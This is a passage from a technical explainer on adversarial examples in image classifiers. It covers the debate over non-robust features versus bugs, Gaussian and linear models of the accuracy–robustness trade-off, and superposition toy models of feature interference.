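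The fixed rule also shows how often the network's predictions follow the robust features. The network assigned 43.7% of ordinary test photographs to their true class and 16.2% to the next class on the list, which is the prediction expected from robust features. Ilyas and colleagues then built a fixed-target dataset by attacking an adversarially trained network. Small perturbations rarely change such a network's output, so these attacks should add few predictive non-robust features. A network trained on this dataset assigned only 5.8% of test photographs to their true class and 65.5% to the next class. When they used the same robust network to build a random-target dataset, accuracy on the true labels was 25.2%, compared with the 10% expected from guessing. Some of the original 63.3% accuracy may therefore come from features that robust networks use.

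The finding has held up. The networks scored 44% when trained on fixed targets and 55% when trained on random ones on CIFAR-10.1, a test set that other researchers collected later, so the finding doesn't depend on one much-used set of test photographs. Crawford and colleagues got 33.4% with fixed targets and 62.0% with random ones. The fixed-target score is 10 points below the original but more than three times the rate for guessing.

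In *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations*, Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024) proved that perturbations resembling static can teach a network about classes, in a simplified setting with two classes and networks that have one very wide hidden layer. A gradient attack builds its perturbation from the network's first-layer weights, and training changes those weights by adding multiples of the training images. The perturbation is therefore parallel to a weighted sum of all the training images, each multiplied by its label of +1 or −1, plus a small remainder. If the weights in this sum were equal and the classes were the same size, the sum would be proportional to the average image of one class minus the average image of the other. Tanay and Griffin saw such a difference in the perturbation for 3s and 7s.

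Kumano and colleagues also proved that a second network trained on mislabelled attacked images agrees with the first on inputs where simplified versions of both networks give the same answer by a large enough margin. The proof works for any data distribution, but how many inputs meet this condition depends on the data. The proof also assumes that the weights barely change during training, but in practice they can change a great deal and networks can learn new features.

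### How much do non-robust features help?

If non-robust features predict labels, a network that avoids them should lose accuracy. In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) tested this on five sets of small medical images. They first repeated the random-target experiment with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. The new networks reached 59.24% accuracy on PathMNIST, a set of tissue images where guessing gives 11%, and 81.62% on the chest X-rays of PneumoniaMNIST, where guessing gives 50%. The researchers did not use fixed targets, so robust features may have contributed a little.

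They then compared ordinary networks with adversarially trained ones. Adversarial training reduced accuracy by 2 to 12 points, including a drop from 88.55% to 76.08% on PathMNIST. But when the PathMNIST test images were degraded by noise, blur and similar changes, the adversarially trained network was more accurate, at 45.78% compared with 24.89% for the ordinary one. This suggests that the patterns that help on clean images are also fragile under changes that no attacker chose.

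The drop in accuracy is only a rough measure of how useful non-robust features are, because adversarial training may change a network in other ways. Salvatore and colleagues similarly argue that non-robust features alone can't explain why robust networks shrink the whole set of images they assign to a class instead of just ignoring certain features.

A feature's usefulness is an average over images, so a useful feature can still point to the wrong class in some of them. *Natural Jammers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looks for such images by comparing an ordinary ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one on 50,000 ImageNet photographs. The ordinary network alone classified 10.0% of them correctly, and the adversarially trained network alone classified 4.3% correctly. For several other networks with similar training budgets, the share that only the adversarially trained network got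 right was between 4.3% and 5.0%. Zhang and colleagues argue that non-robust features misled the ordinary network on those images.

Filtering out fine detail from the images in the 4.3% group raised the ordinary network's accuracy on them from 0% to 31.8%. On the images that only the ordinary network had got right, a stronger filter lowered its accuracy from 100% to 23.7%. The way the images were selected explains part of this contrast, because accuracy that starts at 0% or 100% can move in only one direction.

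In another test, Zhang and colleagues cropped 2% from the edges of the images. About a third of the misled group dropped out, but other images replaced them, so the group stayed nearly the same size. The researchers take this as evidence that misleading features shift from image to image when the images change. We would also expect this result if many of these images lie near a class boundary, where a slight crop can change the answer in either direction.

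A transplant experiment by Zhang and colleagues is more informative about the features themselves. They combined the fine detail of an image that had misled the ordinary network with the coarse content of an image that both networks had classified correctly. The ordinary network repeated its earlier wrong answer in only 0.17% of cases, so whatever misled it was not a texture that causes the same error in any picture.

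### Two Gaussian clouds

Ilyas and colleagues also analysed a mathematical model in which they could calculate the trade-off between accuracy and robustness exactly. An image x of class y = ±1 comes from a normal distribution with mean yμ and covariance Σ, a matrix that describes how much the data vary in each direction. The most accurate classifier predicts the class from the sign of xᵀΣ⁻¹μ. Σ⁻¹ gives a large weight to directions in which images of the same class barely vary, because even a small difference between the classes is informative there.

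Suppose there are two coordinates, with μ = (1, 0.1) and standard deviations of 1 and 0.05. The best weights are 1 and 40, and the classifier is right 98.7% of the time, compared with 84.1% for one that uses only the first coordinate. But an attacker can move a point from the average of one class to the boundary by changing it by 0.125, almost entirely along the second coordinate. With only the first coordinate, the change would have to be 1.

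The attacker's budget limits ordinary distance, so a move of 0.125 uses the same amount of it in every direction. The classifier in effect measures distance in standard deviations, known as the Mahalanobis distance. By that measure, the same move is 0.125 standard deviations along the first coordinate but 2.5 along the second. In this model, a non-robust feature is a direction in which a short ordinary distance is a long Mahalanobis distance.

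To quantify the mismatch, Ilyas and colleagues let the attacker change an image by any amount, at a cost that grows with the size of the change and with a constant C. They proved that the attack raises the average loss by

tr[ (I + (CΣ − I)⁻¹)² ] − d,

where d is the number of dimensions, I is the identity matrix and tr adds up the diagonal entries. With C = 800, the loss in the example rises by about 3.0. If the two coordinates shared the same total variance equally, it would rise by only 0.01. For any fixed total variance, the increase is smallest when the data vary equally in all directions, because the two kinds of distance then agree up to scale. The formula doesn't contain μ, however. The loss measures how badly the fitted distribution accounts for the attacked image, so the theorem gives the cost of the mismatch but not the rate of wrong answers.

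Adversarial training brings the two distances closer together. For small enough budgets, it leaves the estimate of μ unchanged but replaces Σ with

Σᵣ = ½Σ + (1/λ)I + √( Σ/λ + ¼Σ² ),

where λ gets smaller as the budget grows. This adds variance in every direction, which matters most where the data had very little. With λ = 10 in the example, the weights become about 0.84 and 0.85. The distance from the class average to the boundary rises from 0.125 to 0.77, and accuracy falls from 98.7% to 86.4%.

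The change also reduces the tilt of the boundary. In the example, the angle between the weight vector and the line joining the class averages falls from 83 to 40 degrees. Tanay and Griffin blamed overfitting for the tilt in deep networks, but in this example even the most accurate possible classifier has a steeply tilted boundary. Ilyas and colleagues proved that, for the least favourable choice of μ, the robust classifier's gradient can lie closer to the line between the classes than the ordinary classifier's does. This may help explain why people find the gradients of robust networks easier to interpret.

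Robustness doesn't always reduce accuracy. Ilyas and colleagues describe a similar problem for which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust boundary exists, but ordinary training still finds a fragile one. *A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training* (Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues, 2024) uses a broader linear model, with separate matrices for the variation in the data, the directions the attacker favours and the directions that training protects. It shows that protecting some directions reduces accuracy while protecting others doesn't. If real datasets differ in the same way, this could explain why adversarial training reduced clean accuracy much less on MNIST than on CIFAR-10 in Mądry and colleagues' experiments.

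### Two claims the researchers did not make

The title *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* suggests more than the experiments established, and the abstract says that adversarial examples "can be directly attributed to" non-robust features. After other researchers responded, Engstrom and colleagues, who also wrote the original paper, listed two claims they had not meant to make.

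Ilyas et al. accept that adversarial examples can be bugs. They agree that overfitting, too little data and high dimensionality can all produce them, and that Preetum Nakkiran built some that a new network learns nothing useful from. But they argue that fixing such faults would not be enough, because a network that relies on useful non-robust features would still be vulnerable.

They also do not claim that the dataset is the only cause. Some networks may not learn a useful non-robust feature that exists in the data, and they allow that only certain architectures may be able to learn some of the features behind adversarial examples. The robust dataset supports the narrower conclusion that changing the training images can make a network more robust even when the training method stays the same.

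## Are all adversarial examples made of useful features?

Ilyas and colleagues showed that attacks on an ordinary network can alter patterns that predict labels in unaltered photographs, but they did not show that every successful attack works this way. Three months after their paper appeared, the online journal *Distill* published six comments on it, with replies. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports that two commenters who had doubted that a network could learn from wrong labels rebuilt the experiment independently and got the same result. Since then, researchers have argued mainly about what the result means.

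### Attacks that teach nothing

An attack that makes a network classify a dog as an airplane might make the picture bluer, because airplanes usually appear against the sky. The extra blue would sway any network that had learned the same association. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, tried to build attacks without such patterns by looking for perturbations that fool one network but not similar ones.

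To push an image x towards a target class t, PGD lowers L(f, x, t), the loss of the network f when t is treated as the right answer. Nakkiran added a second term:

L(f, x, t) + average over i of L(fᵢ, x, y),

where y is the true class and the fᵢ are ten other networks. The first term falls as f becomes more confident in t, and the second falls as the other ten become more confident in y. All eleven were ResNet18s, a standard type of image classifier, trained on CIFAR-10 from different random starting weights. Nakkiran then tried the attacked images on a newly trained ResNet18 that had played no part in the attack.

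He also repeated the fixed-target experiment, in which a new network learns from attacked images, each labeled with the class that follows its true class on the list. The last two columns below show the share of ordinary test photographs that this network assigned to their true class and to the next class.

| Attack | Fools f | Same wrong answer from a new network | After training: true class | After training: next class |
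|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, ℓ∞, ε = 8/255 | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, ℓ∞, ε = 8/255 | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, ℓ2, ε = 2.5 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, ℓ2, ε = 2.5 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

Nakkiran's images fooled f almost every time, but the new network learned nothing useful from them about the true classes. Its accuracy of 2.5% is well below the 10% expected from guessing because the visible content of each training image predicted the wrong label. A network that learns from this content will label cats as deer.

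The extra loss term may have lowered the score further. One way to make ten networks more confident that a picture shows a cat is to strengthen the non-robust features of cats, and in this dataset those features also come with the label "deer". Random targets avoid this problem because neither the visible content nor any added cat features then predict the label. When Crawford and colleagues used random targets, the new network reached 11.3%, compared with 62.0% for ordinary PGD. The perturbations therefore carried almost nothing that helps classify real photographs.

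Engstrom and colleagues accept that these adversarial examples are bugs, but argue that PGD must add more than a trace of useful non-robust features. If it added only a trace, a network trained on fixed targets would mostly follow the robust features in the pictures, and in their experiment it did not.

Nakkiran's PGD results are less favourable to this argument. With ℓ∞ attacks, the robust features outweighed the non-robust ones by 40.4% to 23.7%, and with ℓ2 attacks the non-robust features were only narrowly ahead. The 23.7% is still more than twice the rate expected from guessing, so useful non-robust features were present. Whether they outweigh the robust ones seems to depend on the attack and the training.

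### A fragile network for a robust problem

Nakkiran also built a dataset, "adversarial squares", in which no pattern is fragile but ordinary training still produces a fragile network. Each image is the size of a CIFAR-10 image and is either all black (−1) or all white (+1). Each pixel is then shifted at random by up to 0.1, and 10% of the images have the wrong label. A rule that checks whether the average pixel is positive gives the same answer even if an attacker changes every pixel by up to 0.9.

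He trained a ResNet18 on 10,000 of these images until it matched 99.9% of the training labels, including nearly all the wrong ones. A change of 0.01 per pixel then flipped its prediction on almost every test image.

A white image with the label "black" differs from other white images only in its pixel noise. To fit the wrong label, the network has to react strongly to tiny differences, so it reacts just as strongly to an attacker's tiny changes. After a single pass through the training data, before it had memorised the wrong labels, the network was robust. Tanay and Griffin had found something similar in linear classifiers, whose decision boundaries tilted steeply when the classifiers had to fit a few images of pure noise.

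Engstrom and colleagues call the squares a neat demonstration and add that networks trained on squares without label noise or overfitting stay robust, which they take as further evidence that the dataset matters. The experiment shows that memorising wrong labels can cause fragility, but not that it causes much of the fragility of networks trained on photographs, where far fewer labels may be wrong.

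### Is the definition empty?

Nakkiran says that the squares have no non-robust features under any reasonable definition. He does not use the definition of Ilyas and colleagues, which he considers vacuous. He argues that, under that definition, every dataset has non-robust features and every robust feature has a non-robust counterpart that agrees with it on all the data.

Such a twin is easy to construct for the squares. The rule "is the average pixel positive?" matches the label 90% of the time. A second rule could give the same answer when every pixel has a magnitude between 0.9 and 1.1, as in every unaltered image, and the opposite answer otherwise. About 5% of an image's pixels have magnitudes within 0.01 of the 1.1 limit, so an attacker who changes each pixel by 0.01 can push some of them past it and reverse the second rule's answer. The second rule's average match with the label is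 0.8 on ordinary data and −1 under attack. It therefore counts as a useful non-robust feature, although it captures nothing in the data that the robust rule misses.

Engstrom and colleagues did not address this criticism in their reply to Nakkiran. Ilyas and colleagues come closest to an answer when they remark that their definitions do not fully match the intuitive idea of a non-robust feature, and that their experiments establish more than the definitions can express. Engstrom and colleagues leave a more precise framework to future research.

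The experiments can rule out features that are fragile only because they contain a useless part, but they can't rule out the twin. If two networks had both learned the twin rule, attacks on the first would reverse it, and a second network trained on the attacked images could learn a rule that works on ordinary images. The experiments therefore show that separately trained networks come to rely on the same fragile and predictive functions of the image, but not that the data alone determine which functions those are. Engstrom and colleagues allow for this when they say that some architectures may be unable to learn certain non-robust features.

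### Leaked features and copied networks

Two other comments in *Distill* offered different explanations for how a network can learn from wrong labels. One is that the attacks leak faint robust features of the target class into the image. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured this leakage with ten features from a robust linear classifier for CIFAR-10. Each feature is a fixed weighted sum of the pixels, so Goh could calculate exactly how far any perturbation can move it and certify the features as robust to ℓ2 changes of up to 0.25.

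Goh then trained a linear classifier on the random-target dataset, giving it only these ten numbers for each image. It classified 23.5% of ordinary test photographs correctly, so leaked robust features account for some of the 63.3% that Ilyas and colleagues reported. (Goh compares 23.5% with a total of 88%, which matches their figure for Restricted ImageNet, not the one for CIFAR-10.) The true share could be larger, because a deep network might use leaked features that no weighted sum of pixels can capture.

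After training on the fixed-target dataset, the same classifier scored 6.81%, below the 10% expected from guessing, because robust features are misleading in that dataset. Goh certified these ten features as robust only up to half the perturbation size allowed in the attacks, but if the attacks had reversed the features, the score should have risen above 10%. Goh concluded that non-robust features plausibly explain most of the fixed-target result.

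In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) showed that a network can learn from wrong labels even when the images are not perturbed. He trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for only two epochs, to 63.1% test accuracy. He then had it label all 50,000 training images and kept only the 18,768 it got wrong. A new network trained on these unaltered images with the first network's wrong labels classified 49.7% of the test images correctly.

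Wallace trained a network to read MNIST digits, then used it to label the pictures of clothing in FashionMNIST, so that a dress might be labeled "8". A new network trained only on these pictures and labels classified 91.04% of real digits correctly.

Wallace interprets all these results as distillation, in which one network learns from another's outputs. In his view, wrong labels are informative because a trained network produced them, and training on adversarial examples is one way to copy that network. He also gives a toy example with no pattern to learn. He placed 32 points at random on a square, gave them random labels, trained a small network on them and attacked it. He then trained a second network only on the attacked points, and it labelled 23 of the 32 original points correctly.

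Engstrom and colleagues reply that distillation is compatible with their account. The second network can have a different architecture, so it can't be copying the first one's weights. It must be learning the features the first one used, and those features must predict the true labels, or the second network would fail on ordinary photographs. In Wallace's first experiment, for example, a half-trained network might label any green picture "frog". A second network would learn to associate green with frogs, which often gives the right label.

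They also point out that d + 1 random points are enough to recover a linear classifier with d inputs from its labels, but may not be enough to recover a deep network, which is far more flexible. Earlier researchers, for example, could not reconstruct a ResNet-18 from its outputs on random noise. Their best evidence comes from Nakkiran, whose attacked images also carry labels that match the first network's outputs. If matching labels were enough to copy a network, training on these images should have worked as well as training on PGD images, but it failed completely.

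Another difference limits what Wallace's experiments can explain. His half-trained network assigned each label from the image, so the image's visible content could help explain the label. Ilyas and colleagues chose the target class at random or by a fixed rule before they changed any pixels. In their datasets, only the perturbation could contain information about what the first network had learned.

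### Useful to which training method?

The *Distill* experiments all measured usefulness with networks trained to predict labels. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, asked whether non-robust features also help networks that learn without labels. They used three such methods:

- Contrastive learning trains a network to give similar outputs for two altered copies of the same picture.
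- Masked image modelling trains it to fill in hidden patches.
- Diffusion training teaches it to remove added noise.

They trained networks with each method on versions of the robust and non-robust datasets. They fitted a linear classifier to each network's hidden activations, using the dataset's labels, and tested it on ordinary photographs. To compare methods fairly, they divided each accuracy by the same method's accuracy with the original images. A feature's overall score is its lowest ratio across the three methods and ordinary supervised training.

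On CIFAR-10, the overall score was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. On Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, the scores were 0.672 and 0.134. The non-robust features of Tiny-ImageNet scored 0.645 with supervised training alone. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts that suit one way of training. They compare these features to a backdoor, a meaningless pattern that someone plants in training images so that a network will associate it with a class.

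The comparison with a backdoor is overstated. Non-robust features predict the labels of unaltered test images, whereas a planted pattern can't help a network classify ordinary photographs because it doesn't occur in them. The low scores also have a simpler explanation. The images in the non-robust dataset look like static or unrelated pictures, and only a faint pattern in them matches the label. A network trained to fill in missing patches without seeing the labels is unlikely to encode that pattern, and the linear classifier then can't use it, however well it predicts the label.

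Li and colleagues' result narrows the meaning of "useful". Non-robust features help a network trained to predict these labels on this kind of data, but may not help otherwise. Mouton and colleagues found a related limit in medical images. On test images degraded by blur, noise and similar changes, networks trained only on non-robust features did barely better than chance on four of five tasks.

Some non-robust features may correspond to something a person would recognise. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) presents evidence that at least some of them respond to the same patterns in the data as robust features, even though their gradients look meaningless. It distinguishes these "entangled" features from non-robust features that have no such link. If that is right, a perturbation that looks like static is poor evidence that the network has learned patterns a person wouldn't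 recognise.

Li and colleagues also found that networks trained on the robust dataset had little robustness against AutoAttack, a strong combination of attacks. They took this as a sign that fragility comes partly from flaws in the model, not only from the data. Bugs of Nakkiran's kind would be an obvious candidate. Crawford and colleagues tested this idea and found that, at perturbation budgets where such a network does much worse than an adversarially trained one, most successful attacks on it used non-robust features. In their view, the robust dataset failed to keep those features out, so the network's low robustness is little evidence about bugs.

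### Measuring the mixture

To sort attacks in this way, Crawford and colleagues needed a test for individual adversarial examples. They reasoned that identically trained networks with different starting weights learn nearly the same predictive features. An attack that alters those features should therefore change the predictions of all such networks, while an attack that exploits a quirk of one network should not affect the others. They call the second kind "adversarial bugs".

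For each attacked network they trained four more from different starting weights and averaged their output probabilities. They then calculated

JS_Δ is the distance between the average outputs for the original and attacked images, divided by the typical distance between the average outputs for ordinary images of those two classes.

The Jensen–Shannon distance is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they diverge. Suppose the average outputs for ordinary cats and dogs are typically 0.8 apart. If an attack makes one network classify a cat as a dog but moves the average output of the other four by only 0.04, JS_Δ is 0.04/0.8 = 0.05, and the example looks like a bug. A value of 1 would mean that the attack changed the other networks' average output as much as replacing a real cat with a real dog typically would.

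The table shows the share of successful PGD attacks on CIFAR-10 networks for which JS_Δ was below 0.10:

| Training | ε = 1/255 | ε = 3/255 | ε = 5/255 | ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 64.3% | 39.6% | 14.5% | 0.2% |
| Sharpness-aware | 27.8% | 16.2% | 3.8% | 0.2% |
| Adversarial | not given | not given | 42.8% | 36.6% |

For the ordinary network, most successful attacks at the smallest budget looked like bugs, and almost none did at 8/255. For the adversarially trained network, the share that looked like bugs also fell, but at larger budgets, from 24.5% at 16/255 to 3.5% at 32/255. Crawford and colleagues infer that bugs often need smaller perturbations than useful features do, and that PGD switches to useful features once the budget is large enough.

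These percentages could exaggerate the number of bugs at small budgets. A change of 1/255 can move a useful feature only slightly. If an image is close to the attacked network's boundary, that slight move may flip the network's answer while barely changing the average output of the others. JS_Δ would then be low even though the attack used a feature that all five networks share. Crawford and colleagues expect bugs and feature-based examples to lie on a continuum.

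They have other evidence for two distinct weaknesses. They built one set of adversarial examples with PGD and another with Nakkiran's loss, both at 16/255, then randomly flipped, cropped, rotated and recoloured the attacked images, as they had done with the training images. The model still assigned the attacker's label to 95.1% of the PGD examples. It did so for only 3.9% of the Nakkiran examples, and assigned 85.7% of them to their original class. The Nakkiran examples are bugs that occupy small regions of image space, so ordinary random changes can move an image out of them.

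This suggested a way to remove bugs without changing the features. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) trains a network so that its loss stays low even when its weights change slightly, which tends to smooth out abrupt changes in the network's output. As the table shows, SAM more than halved the share of apparent bugs at 1/255 and 3/255. Crawford and colleagues also measured the smallest ℓ∞ perturbation needed to fool a network by altering shared features. It averaged 0.013 for both ordinary and SAM networks, and 0.051 for adversarially trained ones. SAM therefore seems to protect against bugs but leave the features as fragile as before.

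It also tests Engstrom and colleagues' claim that fixing bugs would not fix the vulnerability. On CIFAR-10, SAM raised robust accuracy at 3/255 only from 3.7% to 7.5%. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, it nearly eliminated apparent bugs at that budget and raised robust accuracy from 47.7% to 64.0%, but the SAM network's robust accuracy at 8/255 was only 8.3%. Bugs account for some of the failures under weak attacks, but an attacker with a larger budget can succeed without them.

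### How the attacker searches

Some adversarial examples are made of useful features and others are bugs, and the attacker's search method affects which kind it finds. At a perturbation budget of 8/255, almost none of the successful PGD attacks on Crawford and colleagues' ordinary CIFAR-10 network looked like bugs. Yet at the same budget, Nakkiran fooled a network 98.6% of the time with perturbations from which a new network learned nothing. Bugs must therefore be plentiful at that budget, even though PGD rarely finds them. Crawford and colleagues suggest that predictive features have the strongest effect on the loss throughout training, so a search that follows the gradient tends to find those features.

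Nakkiran had to add a term to the loss to get bugs reliably, whereas PGD finds useful features without one. That is a good reason to think features matter more for the attacks people normally use. But it doesn't measure how common each kind is among all perturbations that would fool a network, because PGD samples those very unevenly.

Even with PGD, an extra requirement can change how much useful signal a perturbation contains. A universal perturbation is a single pattern that fools a network when added to many different images. *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* (Park, Wei and colleagues, 2021) compared these patterns with ordinary perturbations on a ten-class version of ImageNet. When magnified, universal perturbations contained recognisable pieces of the target class, such as dog heads and birds, and they kept some of their effect when shifted across the image. Ordinary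 perturbations looked like static, and shifting them by more than eight pixels reduced their success to chance.

Universal perturbations have more recognisable patterns than ordinary ones, but a new network learns less from them. When Park and colleagues repeated the random-target experiment with both kinds, the new network reached 74.5% accuracy on ordinary test images after training on ordinary perturbations, but only 23.2% after training on universal ones. Accuracy also fell as each perturbation was built to work on more images, from 57.4% for 8 images to 34.3% for 16 and 21.8% for 32. Part of this drop may come from the network memorising patterns that recur across many training images without learning anything more general from them.

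## How can superposition make a network fragile?

A network can be fragile because of how it stores features, even if every feature is robust in the data. According to the interference account, this happens when the features are in superposition, because an attacker can then make many small overlaps between them add up.

### Three features in two dimensions

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example in which a network stores the values of three features as two numbers. Each feature has an arrow of length one, and the three arrows lie in a plane at 120° to each other. The network multiplies each arrow by its feature's value and adds the results. To read a feature back, it takes the dot product of this sum with that feature's arrow. The dot product of any two different arrows is −½.

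If only the first feature is active, with value 1, the three readouts are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. A ReLU sets the negative readouts to zero, which recovers all three values exactly. If the first two features both have value 1, the readouts are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the network recovers each active feature at half its true strength. If all three have value 1, the arrows cancel and the network stores (0, 0), just as it does when no feature is active, so no decoder could tell those two inputs apart.

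The arrangement therefore works well only if the features rarely occur together. Researchers call features sparse if they are zero on most inputs. Many features of natural images are plausibly sparse. For example, most parts of most pictures don't contain a dog's head.

### Why sparse data make packing worthwhile

Elhage and colleagues studied this trade-off in a toy model. Its input x is a list of M feature values, each of which is zero with probability S and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The model compresses the list into d numbers and then tries to rebuild it:

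h = Wx,  x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

Column i of the matrix W is the direction of feature i, and b is a list of constants called biases. The entry of WᵀW in row i and column j is the dot product of directions i and j, which is how much the readout of feature i changes when feature j rises by 1. If every feature had its own dimension, WᵀW would have ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The off-diagonal entries are the interference. Training minimises the squared difference between x and x′, with more weight on the more important features.

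Without the ReLU, the best the model can do is keep the d most important features at right angles and drop the rest. Adding another feature would let the model reconstruct it, but interference would add at least as much error as this removed. With the ReLU, negative interference on an inactive feature adds no error, because the output is zero anyway. A negative bias lets the ReLU remove small positive interference too. The bias also weakens active features, so the model compensates by making their vectors slightly longer.

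Shi and colleagues calculate how much a model gains by storing two features in one dimension. Suppose each feature is independently 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and the model gives them opposite directions, so that h = x₁ − x₂. The ReLU decoder makes a mistake only when both features are active, so its expected squared error is 2p². A model that stores only the first feature and always answers zero for the second has an expected squared error of p. Storing both features therefore gives a lower error whenever p is below ½. At p = 0.05, the error is 0.005 instead of 0.05. A linear decoder could recover only half the variance of each feature, however sparse the data.

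Trained models behave much as this calculation suggests. Elhage and colleagues trained a model to represent five features of different importance in two dimensions. On dense data, it kept only the two most important features. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, it stored four features as two pairs of opposite directions, called antipodal pairs. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

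The arrangement also depends on which features occur together. Elhage and colleagues trained a model with ten dimensions on two sets of ten features. The features in each set were always active together. The model placed features within a set at nearly right angles, so most of the interference fell between the sets. In smaller models, features that never occurred together tended to point in opposite directions. Training puts interference where ordinary data will seldom trigger it, but an attacker's inputs don't have to follow the patterns in that data.

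More training data wouldn't necessarily remove the weakness that superposition creates. Elhage and colleagues point out that superposition can be the best solution even with unlimited sparse data. More data should, however, reduce overfitting, to which Tanay and Griffin attributed tilted boundaries.

### Moving one feature through many others

Without superposition, the row of WᵀW that produces the first readout is (1, 0, 0, 0, …). With superposition, it might be (1, 0.2, −0.2, 0.2, …). On an ordinary input, only a few features are active, and their contributions partly cancel. An attacker can slightly raise every feature with a positive entry and lower every feature with a negative one, so that every change increases the first readout.

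We can calculate how far this moves a readout if the M directions have length one and spread evenly over the d dimensions. "Evenly" here means that WWᵀ = (M/d)·I, where I is the identity matrix. Mathematicians call such a set of directions a tight frame, and the three arrows at 120° are an example. Before the ReLU, the readout of feature i is gᵢ·x + bᵢ, where gᵢ is row i of WᵀW. If wᵢ is the direction of feature i, then gᵢ = Wᵀwᵢ, and its squared length is

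‖gᵢ‖² = wᵢᵀ(WWᵀ)wᵢ = (M/d)·‖wᵢ‖² = M/d.

An attacker with an ℓ2 budget of ε does best by changing x along gᵢ, which moves the readout by

ε · ‖gᵢ‖ = ε√(M/d).

With 100 features in 20 dimensions, the row has length √5, or about 2.24. An attacker with a budget of 0.1 can therefore move the readout by 0.22, compared with 0.10 if all the features were at right angles. The feature's own entry supplies only a fifth of the row's squared length, and the other 99 entries, with a typical size of 0.20, supply the rest. An attacker could move the readout by 0.20 without changing the feature itself, by changing the other 99 features by about 0.01 each. Without superposition, the same changes would not move it at all. A random perturbation of size 0.1 would typically move the readout by only 0.022.

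No arrangement of the feature directions can remove this effect for every feature. Shi and colleagues give a lower bound on the total squared overlap between unit-length directions, which implies that the rows of WᵀW have an average squared length of at least M/d. An arrangement that makes some features less vulnerable than this average must therefore make others more vulnerable.

The calculation assumes that the attacker controls the features directly, but an attacker on an image classifier controls pixels, which the earlier layers turn into features. A small pixel budget might not allow those 99 coordinated changes, or it might allow much larger ones. The calculation also leaves out the ReLU. If an inactive feature has a readout of −0.3 before the ReLU, a shift of 0.22 leaves its output at zero.

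Only the part of the readout's shift that comes through other features is clearly an error. In the model without superposition, the readout moves by 0.10 because the attacker has changed the feature itself by 0.10, and the model reproduces that change correctly. An adversarial example must leave the correct answer unchanged, but an autoencoder (a model that rebuilds its own input) has no class label to hold fixed.

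### Attacks on the toy model

Elhage and colleagues measured how much damage an attack could do as superposition formed. They limited each perturbation's ℓ2 norm to a tenth of the average input's. Gradient-based attacks worked poorly because, on very sparse data, the ReLU outputs were zero about 99% of the time, leaving no gradient to follow. So they calculated the best attack on each feature directly from WᵀW, as above, and kept the most damaging one.

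Vulnerability rose more than threefold as the data became sparser and the model moved into superposition. The rise closely followed the number of features per dimension, which the researchers estimated as the sum of the squared entries of W divided by d. The sum roughly counts the stored features, because the direction of a stored feature has length about one and that of a dropped feature has length about zero. The calculation gives a similar relationship for a single readout, since the square of its largest shift is ε² times M/d.

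Elhage and colleagues were hesitant to speculate about how far superposition causes adversarial examples in real networks, and noted that there were compelling explanations that didn't involve it. They also found that adversarial training reduced superposition in the toy model, but that eliminating it took attacks 80% as large as the input.

Gorton and Lewis extended these experiments with 100 features and 20 hidden dimensions. They trained 30 models on data with between 100% and 10% of features active. Their main attack added a little noise to get around the missing gradients, then took one gradient step. Vulnerability again rose with superposition. When they repeated the original attack, the correlation between vulnerability and features per dimension was about 0.99.

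Gorton and Lewis changed the amount of superposition by changing the sparsity of the data, so the models also faced different test inputs. They argue that this should, if anything, hide the effect, because sparser inputs leave more ReLUs at zero, which makes them harder to attack. That argument is reasonable, but a correlation of 0.99 across models trained on different data doesn't by itself show which difference between the models is responsible for the effect.

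The one clear interruption in this rise was a dip in vulnerability when the models stored their features as antipodal pairs. Gorton and Lewis don't settle why, but the ReLU may explain part of the dip. In an antipodal pair, each feature interferes with only one other, and always negatively. An attacker can weaken an active feature by raising its opposite, but can't use interference to switch on an inactive feature. In a denser arrangement, many directions overlap positively, so small increases in many features can push an inactive one above zero.

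Gorton and Lewis then trained a new set of models on an equal mix of clean and attacked inputs. At a given level of sparsity, these models were less vulnerable than the ordinary ones and had fewer features per dimension. In one pair they examined closely, average interference was about twice as high in the ordinary model as in the robust one. In the ordinary model, clean inputs activated a few features that barely interfered with each other, while attacked inputs activated many that interfered more strongly. In the robust model, clean and attacked inputs produced similar patterns.

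Comparing models trained at the same sparsity is a useful check, because the clean data no longer differ. But Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) point out in *Superposition as Lossy Compression* that the measure of superposition changes if all the weights are multiplied by a constant. By shrinking every direction a little, adversarial training could lower the apparent number of features per dimension, the average interference and the effect of an attack, even if the model still stored every feature.

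*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) suggests that shrinkage isn't the whole explanation. It reports that adversarially trained models drop some features altogether, and that the dropped features have more interference on average than the retained ones. The retained features mostly form nearly antipodal pairs, the arrangement at which Gorton and Lewis saw the dip.

The amount of superposition doesn't fully determine how vulnerable a model is. Gorton and Lewis found that adversarially trained models were often more robust than ordinary models with the same number of features per dimension. They suspect that some arrangements of feature directions are less vulnerable than others. Adversarial training may not reduce superposition in larger networks, since Bereska and colleagues found image classifiers in which it increased their own estimate of the number of features.

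### A task with a right answer

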